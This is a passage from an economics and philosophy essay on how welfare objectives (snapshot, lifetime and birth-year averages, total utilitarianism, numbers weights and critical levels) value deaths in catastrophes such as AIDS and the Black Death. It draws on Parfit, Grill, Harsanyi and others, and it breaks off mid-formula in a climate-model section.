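However, he assumed that treated patients would live only three more years and never work again. Treatment then lowers average consumption, because each patient consumes a share of output without adding to it. Judged by the average consumption of the living, letting patients die would be an improvement, even if the drugs were free. In reality, many treated patients go back to work and live for decades. Their work offsets much of the fall in average consumption, but their survival also removes the gain that other people would have had from their deaths.

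### Counting the deaths

Income per person doesn't measure the loss of these lives. To account for it, Jamison, Sachs and Wang (2001), in *The Effect of the AIDS Epidemic on Economic Welfare in Sub-Saharan Africa*, subtract the value of the lives lost from income. They value an adult death at 100 times annual income per person, near the low end of the range of 75 to 180 times in the studies they draw on.

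Between 1990 and 2000, an African adult's chance of dying in a given year rose by about 0.35 percentage points. Valuing each death at 100 years of income, this is equivalent to each adult losing 35 percent of a year's income. Adults make up about half the population, so the loss is around 17 percent of income per person, or 1.7 percent a year over the decade. Income per person was also falling by 0.9 percent a year, so welfare fell by a total of 2.6 percent a year.

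The estimate is rough. At one point Jamison and colleagues don't count adults as half the population and put the loss over the decade at 27 percent, which would be about 3 percent a year. But even by the lower figure, which does count them as half, AIDS deaths did about twice as much damage as the fall in incomes.

In the worst-hit countries the losses were far larger. Jamison and colleagues estimate that AIDS reduced welfare in Botswana by more than 8 percent a year. They also calculate that AIDS cut the expected lifetime earnings of a 22-year-old man there with 12 years of education from 101 to 61 times average annual income. His pay at each age was the same in both cases, but AIDS made him much less likely to live long enough to earn it. The pay figures come from Madagascar because recent ones for Botswana were not available.

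Crafts and Haacker use a related method based on life expectancy. They treat lifetime welfare as the utility of a year's income multiplied by the number of years a person can expect to live. If the value of a life-year, v, stays constant, a fall in life expectancy from L₀ to L₁ is as bad as losing this share of income:

1 − (L₁/L₀)^v.

By their figures, life expectancy in South Africa in 2004 was 44.1 years and would have been 66.7 without AIDS. With no discounting and a v of 2.7, the average Adhami and colleagues found across 101 countries, this reduction is equivalent to losing about two thirds of income for life. The forecasts of a 9 percent gain and an 8 percent loss in output per person are both small in comparison.

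Crafts and Haacker's value for a death is very uncertain because they had no estimates from sub-Saharan Africa and extrapolated from richer countries. For a country with an income of $1,000 per person, the value of a statistical life could be anywhere from $25,500 to $733,600, depending on how quickly it rises with income. At the bottom of that range, a death would be valued at about 25 years of income instead of the 100 that Jamison and colleagues assume.

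### How the gain compares with the deaths

Survivors became richer where land had been scarce and the population stayed low for generations, as in England and northern Italy after the Black Death. The gain took years to appear and was larger for workers who were free to bargain. The Black Death may be a better guide to the initial disruption in a modern economy than to how long a gain would last, since production now relies less on land and more on specialists and trade.

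Even the medieval gain was small relative to the deaths. If 40 percent of people died and income per survivor rose by 50 percent, total output would still fall by 10 percent. Total welfare would fall much further. With logarithmic utility and a v of 2, close to the estimate for Ethiopia in 2019, survivors' consumption would have to rise almost fourfold to keep total welfare from falling. The largest rise mentioned above, 87 percent for unskilled workers in Florence, is far smaller, and it was in one group's wages while average income fell.

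In Young's forecast, a permanent gain of 5.6 percent for 50 million people is worth 2.8 million years of average income annually. If each death counts as a loss of 100 years of income, 18 million deaths are a loss of 1.8 billion years. With no discounting and constant incomes, the gain would take more than 600 years to equal that loss. With a discount rate of 3 percent, and most of the deaths occurring before 2040, the loss would be roughly eight times the gain. It would still be about twice the gain if each death counted as only 25 years of income. These figures exclude the tens of millions of people who would never be born.

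## Whose welfare is averaged, and what happens to the dead

Young's forecast that AIDS would make future South Africans better off measures the welfare of the people alive at each date. The same choice can make any mass death look harmless or beneficial in a growth model. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Welfare is the average over the people now alive.
2. The dead are not alive.
3. The survivors are no poorer than they were.
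4. Therefore welfare has not fallen.

If the survivors are richer, the same reasoning implies that welfare has risen. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

A catastrophe does not always make the survivors poorer, but it may well do so if it destroys machines, kills specialists or slows research. Survivors also grieve, fall ill and look after orphans, and a utility function that depends only on consumption leaves this out. Even if the survivors were as well off as before in every respect, the deaths of half of humanity would still be a disaster, above all for the people who died.

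The problem is that welfare is defined as the average over people now alive. This average covers everyone before the catastrophe but only the survivors afterwards, so it can rise even though nobody's life has improved. Similarly, a hospital that tracked only the average health of its living patients would improve its score whenever a very sick patient died.

### Three denominators

Suppose a catastrophe kills a share x of the population, and each survivor then has welfare u in a given year. The snapshot average for that year is u, whatever x is.

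A fixed-group average divides total welfare by the number of people alive before the event. It counts each dead person as zero, the value that growth models already assign to being dead, so it equals (1 − x) · u. Because the divisor is constant, this average ranks outcomes exactly as the total objective does for that group. The philosopher Grill (2023) makes the same point in *The Sum of Averages*, that maximizing the average and maximizing the total lead to the same recommendations for any constant population.

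The lifetime average adds up each person's welfare from birth to death, then averages over people. Someone who dies at 40 stays in the calculation, with 40 years of welfare instead of 80.

In a hypothetical group of ten people of the same age, each expects to live to 80 with one unit of welfare a year. Five die at 40, and the other five then enjoy 5 percent more welfare a year until they die at 80.

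| Measure | Nobody dies early | Five die at 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot average, each year after the deaths | 1 | 1.05 | +5% |
| Fixed-group average, each year after the deaths | 1 | 0.525 | −47.5% |
| Lifetime average | 80 | 61 | −24% |

The five who die have 40 units each. The five survivors have 82 each, 40 from the first half of their lives and 42 from the second. Together the ten have 610 units, an average of 61.

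Growth models add up welfare over time. Over the 80 years, the fixed-group average sums to 40 + 21 = 61, the same as the lifetime average. The snapshot average sums to 40 + 42 = 82, which is a survivor's lifetime welfare, so using it amounts to evaluating the catastrophe as if one were certain to survive it.

The survivors' welfare would have to double to bring the lifetime average back to 80. With the utility function 7 − 1/c from the first section, even infinite consumption would raise welfare by only 17 percent, and the 5 percent gain in the example requires 43 percent more consumption. With the logarithmic version and the same value of a life-year, doubling welfare would require consumption to rise about 400-fold.

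Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, separates the instantaneous population, which is the people alive at one time, from the timeless population, which is everyone who ever lives. The instantaneous population can shrink because people die young, or without shortening anyone's life, for instance if the same people are born further apart in time. If consumption per person is the same in both cases, the snapshot average at that date is also the same, but the lifetime average falls only when people die young.

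### When people below the average die

The snapshot average can also rise even if no survivor is better off. Suppose a person's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is their consumption. Four fifths of the population consume 1 each and have a welfare of 6, while the poorest fifth consume a quarter as much and have a welfare of 3, so the average is 5.4. If the poorest fifth die and nobody else's life changes, average welfare rises by 11 percent, to 6, and total welfare falls by 11 percent.

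In a population with many levels of welfare, once the worst-off people have died, others are below the new average, and their deaths can raise it again. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls it absurd that an average over people now alive would improve if "all but the most ecstatic were killed". Grill restates the objection in terms of death alone, because a defender could say that the conclusion seems absurd because killing also has bad side effects. Under such an average, someone whose welfare will stay below average makes things better by dying at once, even if their remaining years would have been good.

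This problem does not appear in models where everyone consumes the same amount. Real disasters often kill the poor, the old and the sick at higher rates, so average consumption can rise even if no survivor consumes more. Young's calculation for AIDS treatment is an example, because he assumed that treated patients would consume but never work again. Economists therefore cannot conclude from a rise in average income after a disaster that the survivors became richer unless they know who died.

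Averaging over whole lives removes most of the difficulty. If a person with a welfare of 3 a year dies at 40 instead of 80, that life loses 120 units and the average lifetime welfare falls. Parfit and Grill both make this reply. Grill notes an exception for people whose remaining years would be bad for them, but an earlier death might actually be better for those people.

### The jump at extinction

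When a catastrophe spares all capital, the snapshot average rises with every additional death as long as someone survives. The figures below use the formula for the survivors' gain, with a capital share of one third, and the utility function 7 − 1/c.

| Share killed | Consumption per survivor | Snapshot average | Fixed-group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 6.21 | 3.10 |
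| 90% | 2.15 | 6.54 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 4.64 | 6.78 | 0.07 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6.90 | 0.007 |
| 100% | – | 0 | 0 |

If only one person out of eight billion survived, the formula would give that person 2,000 times today's consumption and a welfare of 6.9995. The snapshot average would be about one unit higher than before the catastrophe, despite almost eight billion deaths. If the survivor also died, it would fall by about seven units.

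The consumption figures near the bottom of the table are unrealistic, because a handful of people could not run the world's factories. But the jump doesn't depend on these figures, since it also occurs in the first section's table, where survivors gain nothing.

When everyone is dead, there is nobody left to average over, so economists set welfare to zero, the value they assign to being dead. They count the dead as zero if everyone has died but leave them out of the average if anyone survives. The same death therefore counts as a loss only if nobody else survives, which is hard to justify. Parfit also thought that the step from killing 99 percent of people to killing 100 percent mattered most, but his reason was the future generations that extinction would rule out.

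### Not knowing who one will be

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Weymark (2013) explains in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* that Harsanyi wanted to find out what someone who cared about everyone impartially would prefer for society. He imagined a person who thinks they have "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual" (quoted in *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*), with that individual's tastes and circumstances. If this person chooses rationally under uncertainty, they will rank societies by average utility.

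Harsanyi's method ranks the catastrophe in the ten-person example above as worse than no catastrophe. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten has a 50 percent chance of a life worth 40 units and a 50 percent chance of one worth 82. The expected value is 61, compared with 80 if nobody dies early. The person would choose the catastrophe only if they were guaranteed to survive it, and that choice would not be impartial.

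Parfit makes a similar complaint about using this kind of argument to decide how many people should exist. If the choice affects who will exist, people who assume they will exist whatever they choose are not choosing impartially. He compares them to people who choose a principle that would disadvantage women while assuming they will be men.

One proposed remedy is to include a chance of never existing, which some writers think would lead to the total objective. Parfit rejects this too, arguing that people can imagine a history in which they never existed but can't suppose that they might never exist in the actual one. He concludes that the method doesn't work for choices about the number of people.

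Death doesn't raise this difficulty, because anyone can suppose that they might die at 40. Harsanyi's argument is therefore strong when the question is whether people already alive will die early, and in that case it supports the fixed-group or lifetime average.

Parfit adds an example of how the method goes wrong by ignoring the number of people. In Hell One, the last ten people in history suffer agony for 50 years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer equally badly for 50 years minus a day. Someone certain to live in one of them would choose Hell Two to avoid a day of suffering. Yet Hell Two contains almost a million times as much agony, and Parfit thinks it is clearly worse.

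Harsanyi's average uses utilities that describe how people choose between risky options. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such utilities need not measure how well off people are. That would weaken Harsanyi's case for adding or averaging welfare at all, but it would not justify leaving out the dead.

### Averaging over everyone who ever lives

Although the lifetime average counts early deaths, Parfit rejects it because of what it implies about births. If Adam and Eve had wonderful lives, adding a billion billion people with lives almost as good would lower the lifetime average. These extra people would harm nobody and would be glad to be alive, so Parfit finds it absurd to call their existence bad.

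The best-known version of this objection concerns ancient Egypt. Suppose a child born today will have 60 units of lifetime welfare. The birth raises the lifetime average if the average over everyone else is 50, and lowers it if that average is 70. Evidence that the ancient Egyptians lived very well would therefore make it more likely that having a child is bad. As Parfit says, research in Egyptology can't be relevant to the decision whether to have children.

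Excluding past lives from the average doesn't solve the problem. In another of Parfit's cases, a disease makes nearly everyone in the world sterile, and French scientists can make only enough antidote for France. All other nations die out. The French, who would have been the best-off people for centuries without the disease, do slightly worse because they can no longer import art, literature or technology. The average over present and future lives still rises, because billions of people with good but less fortunate lives are never born.

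The French case requires no early deaths, so it illustrates the effect of missing births. A lifetime average would count the 18 million AIDS deaths in Young's forecast as losses, but it would count people who were never born as a loss only if their lives would have been better than average.

If we consider only the deaths, the Egyptians hardly affect the result. Suppose 100 billion people ever live and a catastrophe takes 40 units of welfare from each of four billion of them. The lifetime average falls by 1.6 units however well the Egyptians lived, because their welfare is the same with and without the catastrophe. Counting past people spreads the loss over a larger population, which makes the fall in the average smaller but can't turn it into a rise.

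For births, the effect of the past is easy to calculate. If N people have an average lifetime welfare of b, adding m people with a welfare of w changes the average by

m · (w − b) / (N + m).

When N is much larger than m, this is close to m · (w − b) / N. Each extra life then counts for its own welfare minus a threshold b, and these contributions add up. Philosophers call this kind of rule critical-level utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average objective approaches it when there are enough lives that present choices cannot affect.

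They argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice. If so, even someone who averages over all lives may have to accept arguments for preventing existential catastrophe that rest on how many people could live in the future. The result depends on the background average, b. Many people in the past died as children, which suggests that b is fairly low, so most future lives would probably count as gains. But it is still odd for the value of those lives to depend on child mortality thousands of years ago.

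### Averaging by year of birth

Grill tries to keep the lifetime average while making the distant past irrelevant. Grill's proposal is to average the lifetime welfare of everyone born in the same year and then add up these averages over all years:

V = Σ aₜ,

where aₜ is the average lifetime welfare of people born in year t. If the ten people in the example were all born in the same year, the average for that year would fall from 80 to 61, so the early deaths would count as a loss.

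This result depends on counting each life in its year of birth. Suppose instead that each life counted in every year the person was alive, and that two people are born in the same year. The first lives to 80 and has a lifetime welfare of 90. The second has a lifetime welfare of 50 if they live to 80, or 48 if they die at 70. If both live to 80, the average is 70 for 80 years, and the yearly averages sum to 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and then 90 for ten years, and the sum is 5,730. Dying earlier makes the second person's life worse but raises the sum by 130. Grill finds the same fault in counting a life in the year of death or at its midpoint.

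Growiec and Prettner cite Grill's view as the philosophical counterpart of their Millian objective. Their formula, however, values consumption at each moment, which makes it a snapshot average, the kind Grill rejects. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, note that economists often fail to say whether they mean a snapshot or a lifetime average. They find the lifetime reading natural when each period in a model stands for a generation. The snapshot reading fits better when time is continuous and consumption changes from moment to moment, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. The choice matters little if everyone lives or everyone dies, but it determines whether the death of half the population counts as a loss.

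Grill's version can give a higher score to a history in which everyone is worse off. Tarsney and colleagues show this with two possible histories of the same three people. In one, people with lifetime welfare of 31 and 21 are born in the first period, and a person with 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. In the other, the person with 21 is born in the second period instead, and all three people lose one unit. The averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

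They also doubt that Grill has escaped the Egyptian objection. The welfare of ancient Egyptians would still affect whether it was good for their contemporaries in Central America to have children, even though neither group knew the other existed.

A mass death can raise Grill's score if the survivors' gain lasts long enough. Suppose everyone normally lives 80 years at one unit of welfare a year, and a catastrophe kills half of every age group. People have 40 years left on average, so the deaths lower average lifetime welfare for each living birth year by about 20 units. A permanent 5 percent gain for survivors restores one unit, so the net loss is 19 units for each of 80 birth years, or 1,520 in all. Every later birth year gains four units. Without discounting, the later gains exceed the loss after 380 years, even if the population never recovers.

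Averaging by birth year does not remove the jump at extinction either. Grill imagines a future in which only one person is alive at any time, and each lives happily and clones herself on her deathbed. This future would score as well as one with billions of equally happy people. For anyone who finds this unacceptable, Grill suggests giving separate value to population size, perhaps for the first million births in each period.

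Grill defends time-indexed averages but would not use their sum to judge a catastrophe that kills people now alive. Averaging over those people is what makes a mass death look harmless, and Grill rejects it because helping someone would not become half as valuable if the world turned out to contain twice as many people as everyone had thought. Grill therefore averages only over future people whose lives are worth living, and says that the welfare of people already alive needs some other treatment.

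### What the average does well

The snapshot average is a good measure of living standards. India produces more than Switzerland, but its people are poorer on average. Grill points out that a large total could come from people who are flourishing or from a huge number whose lives are barely worth living, while a high average shows that many people are doing well. Averaging over only the survivors of a plague is also the right way to measure how well they lived. If premise 1 defined living standards, the argument at the start of this section would be sound, but its conclusion would be only that living standards had not fallen.

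Averaging also has some appeal for choices about how many people will be born. Parfit showed that the total objective leads to his Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better under the total objective. Many people would prefer the smaller population, which has higher average welfare.

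Grill thinks it matters that future generations live well, but not that more people are alive at any one time. Suppose someone sets up a trust fund for a descendant who will be born in 2207. If the population that year is twice as large as expected, Grill finds it plausible that the benefit is worth half as much. Others will disagree, but the view is at least coherent for people whose existence is still undecided.

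Adding up averages over time brings back a version of Parfit's problem. In Grill's example, five million years of humanity at a welfare level of 1,000, close to the best possible life, would score no higher than five billion years at a level of 1. Grill is willing to accept this because a longer future for humanity seems more valuable than a larger population.

Economists also use averages because they are convenient, and this is harmless when a policy doesn't affect how many people live or how long they live. Averaging isn't necessarily harmless when economists apply the same formula to a pandemic or a war, because deaths change the number of people they divide by.

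Economists could report the snapshot average alongside a count of deaths. In the ten-person example, they would report that the survivors' welfare rose by 5 percent and that five people each lost 40 years of life. But a planner choosing between faster growth and a lower risk of death must decide how much of one to give up for the other. A planner who uses only the snapshot average assigns the lost years a value of zero.

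## How the total objective prices a death, and what lies in between

Under the total objective, each year of life that an average person loses in a catastrophe lowers welfare by the equivalent of v − α years of consumption. The person who dies loses v, the value of a year of life, which is about 6 years of consumption for an average American. The survivors gain α, the capital share, because fewer people share the same capital, and the average objective counts only this gain.

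### The cost of one death

Suppose N people share a fixed stock of capital, consume equal amounts and save a constant fraction of output. Total welfare in a given year is N · u(c). When one person dies, the total loses that person's utility, u(c). Consumption per person is proportional to N^(−α), so each survivor's consumption rises by about αc/N. Together the survivors consume αc more, and each extra unit is worth u′(c) to them. The net loss is

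u(c) − α · c · u′(c).

Dividing by c · u′(c) turns utility into years of consumption and leaves v − α.

The survivors' gain equals α because a person who owns an average share of the capital gets a fraction α of their income from it. When that person dies, their work stops, but their capital keeps producing, and the survivors receive the income.

With v at 6 and α at one third, a lost year of life is a net loss of 5.67 years of consumption, because survivors gain about 6 percent of what the dead person loses. Under full automation, the net loss is 5 years, and survivors gain about 17 percent. If consumption is $40,000 a year, the dead person loses $240,000 for each lost year, and survivors gain about $13,000 with α at one third or $40,000 under full automation. These figures, and any below without a named source, are calculations from the model, not published estimates.

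Survivors recover a larger share of the loss where v is lower. When v is 2.7, the average across 101 countries, they recover 12 percent, or 37 percent under full automation. But with ordinary capital the gain fades, by 5.3 percent a year in the Solow model. When v is 6, survivors then recover only about 2 percent of the loss over 40 lost years.

Under the total objective, the loss from a death depends on who dies, because survivors gain what that person would have consumed minus what that person would have produced. When a laborer who owns nothing and spends the whole wage dies, the survivors are no richer, so the loss is the full v. When a retired person with average consumption dies, the survivors gain all of that consumption, so the loss is v − 1. Full automation puts everyone in the retired person's position, because nobody's work adds to output. The same applies to Young's AIDS patients,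 who never work again in his model. Each of their deaths is still a loss if v is above 1, leaving aside the cost of the drugs.

### When half the population dies

The formula v − α is exact only for small losses. In a large catastrophe, survivors become much richer, so each further gain in consumption matters less to them. The figures below use the utility function 7 − 1/c and assume that all capital survives.

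| Share killed | Average, α = 1/3 | Total, α = 1/3 | Average, full automation | Total, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6% | −9.5% | +1.7% | −8.5% |
| 50% | +3.4% | −48.3% | +8.3% | −45.8% |
| 90% | +8.9% | −89.1% | +15.0% | −88.5% |

When half the population dies, full automation increases the rise in average welfare from 3 to 8 percent but hardly changes the fall in total welfare, which goes from 48 to 46 percent. If survivors gained nothing, total welfare would fall by 50 percent, so their gains offset 3 percent of that loss, or 8 percent under full automation.

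Under the total objective, the catastrophe is as bad as a 74 percent cut in everyone's consumption with no deaths. The equivalent cut is still 73 percent under full automation, even though every survivor's consumption doubles.

### Growth accounting with lives included

Adhami and colleagues use the same exchange rate between lives and consumption to measure the progress of whole countries. When total welfare is N · u(c), its growth rate is population growth plus 1/v times the growth of consumption per person. Multiplying by v puts this in units of consumption:

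welfare growth = v · g_N + g_c,

where g_N is population growth and g_c is growth in consumption per person. The result is how fast consumption would have had to grow, with a constant population, to do as much good as the growth that actually took place.

If 1 percent of the population dies and capital is intact, population growth g_N is −1 percent and growth in consumption per person g_c is +α percent, so welfare falls by (v − α) percent. The usual practice of measuring growth per person amounts to setting v to zero.

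Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year across the 101 countries, and welfare grew by 6.2 percent. Population growth accounted for about two thirds of the welfare growth, with v averaging 2.7. At these rates, consumption per person doubled every 33 years and welfare every 12. The ranking of countries also changed a great deal.

| Country | Consumption growth per person | Population growth | Average v | Welfare growth |
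|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.7 | 4.4% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% |

Even a small decline in population can lower total welfare while consumption per person is rising. In Japan in the 2010s, consumption per person grew by 0.4 percent a year and the population fell by only 0.15 percent a year, yet total welfare fell by 0.3 percent a year.

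The size of these effects depends on the value of life. Weighted by population, welfare growth averages 5.9 percent a year in the main calculation. It drops to 4.4 percent if the American value of a statistical life is half as large, or if v is 1 everywhere. In the second case, population growth still accounts for 36 percent of the total.

Most of the extra people came from births. In 24 countries with good records, Adhami and colleagues find that population would have grown by 0.53 percent a year without any fall in death rates, compared with the actual 0.72 percent, so about a quarter of the growth came from longer lives. Adhami and colleagues value a year of life the same whether it comes from a birth or an avoided death, though they accept that the two might differ. The evidence on v comes from risks of dying, so it applies directly to mass death but only by analogy to births. The total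 objective therefore has firmer support for judging a catastrophe than for judging population growth.

Adhami and colleagues make no policy recommendations, because their calculation takes population and consumption as given and contains no model of production. It can't show whether a country's birth rate is too low, which would also depend on how extra people affect pollution, ideas and other people's skills. For the same reason, the formula can measure the welfare effect of a mass death only if the change in consumption comes from another source, such as the model of the survivors' gain.

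### When a death counts as a gain

If v is below α, a death raises total welfare. This can happen even when v is positive and the person's life is better than being dead. With the function 7 − 1/c and α equal to one third, one death would raise total welfare if everyone consumed between $5,700 a year (the neutral level) and $7,600. At that level, the others are so poor that the freed capital helps them more than the dead person loses. Under full automation, the upper limit rises to $11,400.

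With logarithmic utility and the same v of 6 for Americans, the range is much lower, from about $100 to $140 a year, or to $270 under full automation. But real populations have come close to it. The lowest consumption in the data that Adhami and colleagues use is Zimbabwe's in 1995, at about $370 a year, just under 1 percent of the American level in 2006. Their logarithmic function, which starts from an American v of 4.87, gives Zimbabwe a v of 0.23. Because this is less than one third, a death there that left all capital intact would have counted as a small gain.

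Few people would accept this. The problem may come from extrapolating from American wages to people a hundred times poorer. Fixing γ at 2, as in 7 − 1/c, makes it worse. Adhami and colleagues find that this gives a negative v in 1960 for 84 of their 101 countries, which is hard to reconcile with estimates of the value of life in poor countries.

Better data would not fully remove the difficulty. The total objective adds gains and losses across people, so a large enough benefit to the living can outweigh a death. Adhami and colleagues suggest that moral principles other than maximizing welfare, such as Kantian ones, could restrict what a planner may do under either objective. One such restriction, a ban on killing, would stop a planner from causing a mass death but would not help in comparing natural disasters.

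The average objective needs such a restriction far more often, since any average person's death raises it when capital is intact.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the extreme case of trading quality of life for numbers. Ten billion people with a utility of 6 each have a total utility of 60 billion. Ten trillion people with a utility of 0.01 each have a total of 100 billion, so the total objective ranks them higher. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, each of the ten trillion would consume about $8 a year more than the level at which life is no better than being dead.

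Rejecting the total objective does not dispose of the problem, because Parfit reached the same result from premises that don't mention totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out the argument, which works as follows with some invented numbers:

1. A million people have a utility of 6.
2. Another million people come into existence with a utility of 4. They are glad to be alive and nobody else is affected, so the world is no worse.
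3. Everyone's utility then becomes 5.1. The average rises from 5 to 5.1 and inequality disappears, so the world is better.
4. Two million people at 5.1 are therefore better than one million at 6.

Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Avoiding this outcome requires rejecting one of the steps. Step 2 fails under the average objective because the newcomers lower the average.

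Economists have proved similar results from general principles. Adhami and colleagues list three that, with some technical conditions, imply the total objective. The first is that if two outcomes contain the same people, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that outcome is better. The second is that society does not prefer inequality. The third is that adding a person who values living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) note that formal proofs show the Repugnant Conclusion cannot be avoided without giving up some other principle.

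Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agree, for different reasons, that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the conclusion. Some of them distrust the intuition against it, because people can't picture trillions of lives and may think of a life barely worth living as a bad one. They also point out that Parfit later called part of his earlier reasoning a mistake, because he decided that an implausible conclusion isn't enough to defeat a strong argument.

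In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit tries to avoid it by defending the idea that some goods are better than any quantity of lesser ones. On this view, no number of lives containing only "muzak and potatoes" could make up for the loss of the best things in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection. Suppose a long series of days runs from wonderful to dull, and each differs from the next by no more than a pinprick. Parfit's view then implies that somewhere in the series there are two almost identical kinds of day, yet some number of the better ones outweighs any number of the others, which is also hard to believe.

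Others reply that the huge population could never exist. Scarcity does limit the population that maximizes total welfare. With a fixed stock of capital, adding people raises total welfare only until v has fallen to α. With the function 7 − 1/c and α at one third, the best population is 145 times the current one, and each person has a utility of 1.75. Under full automation, the best population is only 3.5 times the current one, and each person has a utility of 3.5. Both utilities are far below today's American average of 6 but well above zero.

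Logarithmic utility gives a less comforting result. When α is one third, the best population is 24 million times the current one, and each person has a utility of one third. No planet could feed that many people, so a physical limit would apply long before then. Scarcity prevents the worst result in practice, but someone who thinks the ranking itself is wrong can still object to it.

Zuber and colleagues point out that the average objective, like the total objective, can rank many mediocre lives above a few good ones when new lives are added to a population that nobody can change, such as everyone who has already lived. Suppose 1,000 past lives had an average welfare of zero. Adding ten people at 60 raises the average over all lives to 0.59, while adding 2,000 people at 1 raises it to 0.67.

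The Repugnant Conclusion is a weaker objection to the total objective when judging a mass death, though, because it compares populations that might come into existence, while a catastrophe kills people who already exist. An economist can count every death at its full value and still deny that a larger future population is always better. Adhami and colleagues make a related point about their figures, which use the total objective only for people who were actually born or died between 1960 and 2019.

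Some weight on the number of people is also hard to avoid. *Population Ethics* observes that almost everyone would prefer our world of eight billion people to a world with one person who was slightly better off than our average, yet the snapshot average ranks the one-person world higher.

### Giving numbers some weight

A planner can choose something between the average and the total. The simplest family of objectives is

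W = N^ν · u(c),

where the numbers weight ν runs from 0, the average objective, to 1, the total. At ν = 0.5, for example, a population four times as large counts twice as much.

A small loss of life changes W in two ways when capital is intact. If 1 percent of the population dies, the factor N^ν falls by ν percent. Consumption rises by α percent, which raises utility by α/v percent. The loss of life therefore counts as harm when

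ν > α/v.

With v at 6, this threshold is 0.06 when α is one third and 0.17 under full automation. A planner can therefore be much closer to the average objective than to the total one and still count a mass death as a loss. The threshold is higher in poorer places, where v is lower. With v at 2.7, it is 0.12 when α is one third and 0.37 under full automation.

The threshold falls as more people die, because survivors' utility approaches its ceiling while the population keeps shrinking. If half the population dies, the result is a loss for any ν above 0.05, or above 0.12 under full automation. The table gives the change in W in that case, again with the function 7 − 1/c.

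| Numbers weight ν | α = 1/3 | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | +3% | +8% |
| 0.1 | −3% | +1% |
| 0.25 | −13% | −9% |
| 0.5 | −27% | −23% |
| 1 (total) | −48% | −46% |

At a weight of ν = 0.1, adding automation is enough to turn the death of half of humanity from a loss into a gain. Even without automation, the loss is equivalent to only a 17 percent cut in everyone's consumption, compared with 74 percent under the total objective. An objective with a low ν can therefore correctly count the disaster as a loss but still make it look mild.

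Any positive ν also reduces the jump at extinction. If we ignore the survivors' gain, at ν = 0.5 the deaths of the first half of the population remove 29 percent of welfare and the deaths of the second half remove the other 71 percent. When ν is low, much of the jump remains. At ν = 0.1, welfare with one rich survivor out of eight billion people would still be 12 percent of today's level.

Philosophers call such compromises variable-value principles, because under them an extra life is worth more when there are fewer people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Noah, who on this view had a much stronger duty to have children after the Flood than people have today. The same reasoning would make births after a mass death more valuable than births before it.

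These objectives have a serious flaw. Adding a person raises W only if that person's utility is above (1 − ν) times the average. At ν = 0.5 and an average of 6, the threshold is 3, so adding someone with a utility of 2 lowers W, even though that person is glad to be alive and harms nobody.

It can then be better to add a miserable life than several good ones. Suppose 100 people have a utility of 6 and ν is 0.5, so W is 60. Adding 100 people with a utility of 1 lowers W to 49.5. Adding one person with a utility of −6, whose life is much worse than being dead, lowers W only to 59.1. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. The average objective also implies it, but the total objective does not.

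There is no obvious way to measure ν. Economists estimate v from the risks people accept at work, but they can't estimate ν that way. An economist who uses an intermediate weight should therefore report results for several values of ν.

### Critical levels

Another approach is critical-level utilitarianism, which the lifetime average comes to resemble when the background population is large. With a critical level of k, the objective is

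W = Σ (uᵢ − k).

With a critical level k, a life has to be better than k to improve the world. If k is high enough, the huge population in the Repugnant Conclusion has a negative score. But some lives then lower the score even though the people living them are glad to be alive, so critical levels also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder version in which lives between zero and k are neutral. It also notes that k is hard to choose, because it has to be high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and low enough not to reject clearly good lives.

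The effect of a critical level on the welfare loss from an early death depends on how often the planner subtracts it. Suppose a person expects to live 80 years at a utility of 6 per year, or 480 units, and the critical level for a whole life is 160. If the person dies at 40, lifetime welfare falls to 240, and the planner still subtracts 160 because the person has lived. The death reduces welfare by 240 units, the same as under the total objective. A critical level for whole lives therefore lowers the value of births without lowering the welfare loss from killing people who already exist.

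If the planner instead subtracts a critical level of 2 units for each year a person is alive, the death avoids 80 units of deductions and the loss falls to 160. Economists might easily do this by accident, because growth models calculate welfare year by year. Even so, it has little effect on the loss from a mass death, since losing half the population lowers total welfare by 47 percent instead of 48. A single death would count as a gain only if the critical level exceeded 5.67 out of today's 6, or 5 under full automation.

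### Population weights in a climate model

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, test how a numbers weight affects policy choices. They compare an emission path that continues past trends with two that limit warming to 3 °C and 2 °C. Cutting emissions lowers consumption at first but reduces later damage from warming and makes human extinction less likely.

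The model starts from a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year. Above 1 °C of warming, each further degree adds b to that chance. The model weights all generations equally and discounts later ones only because they may never exist. Because humanity could last a long time, the calculation has to run for at least 10,000 years to capture the benefits of a safer climate.

For a history that ends after generation T, welfare is

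W = N_T^(ν−1) · Σ nₜ · [u(cₜ) − u(c̄)],

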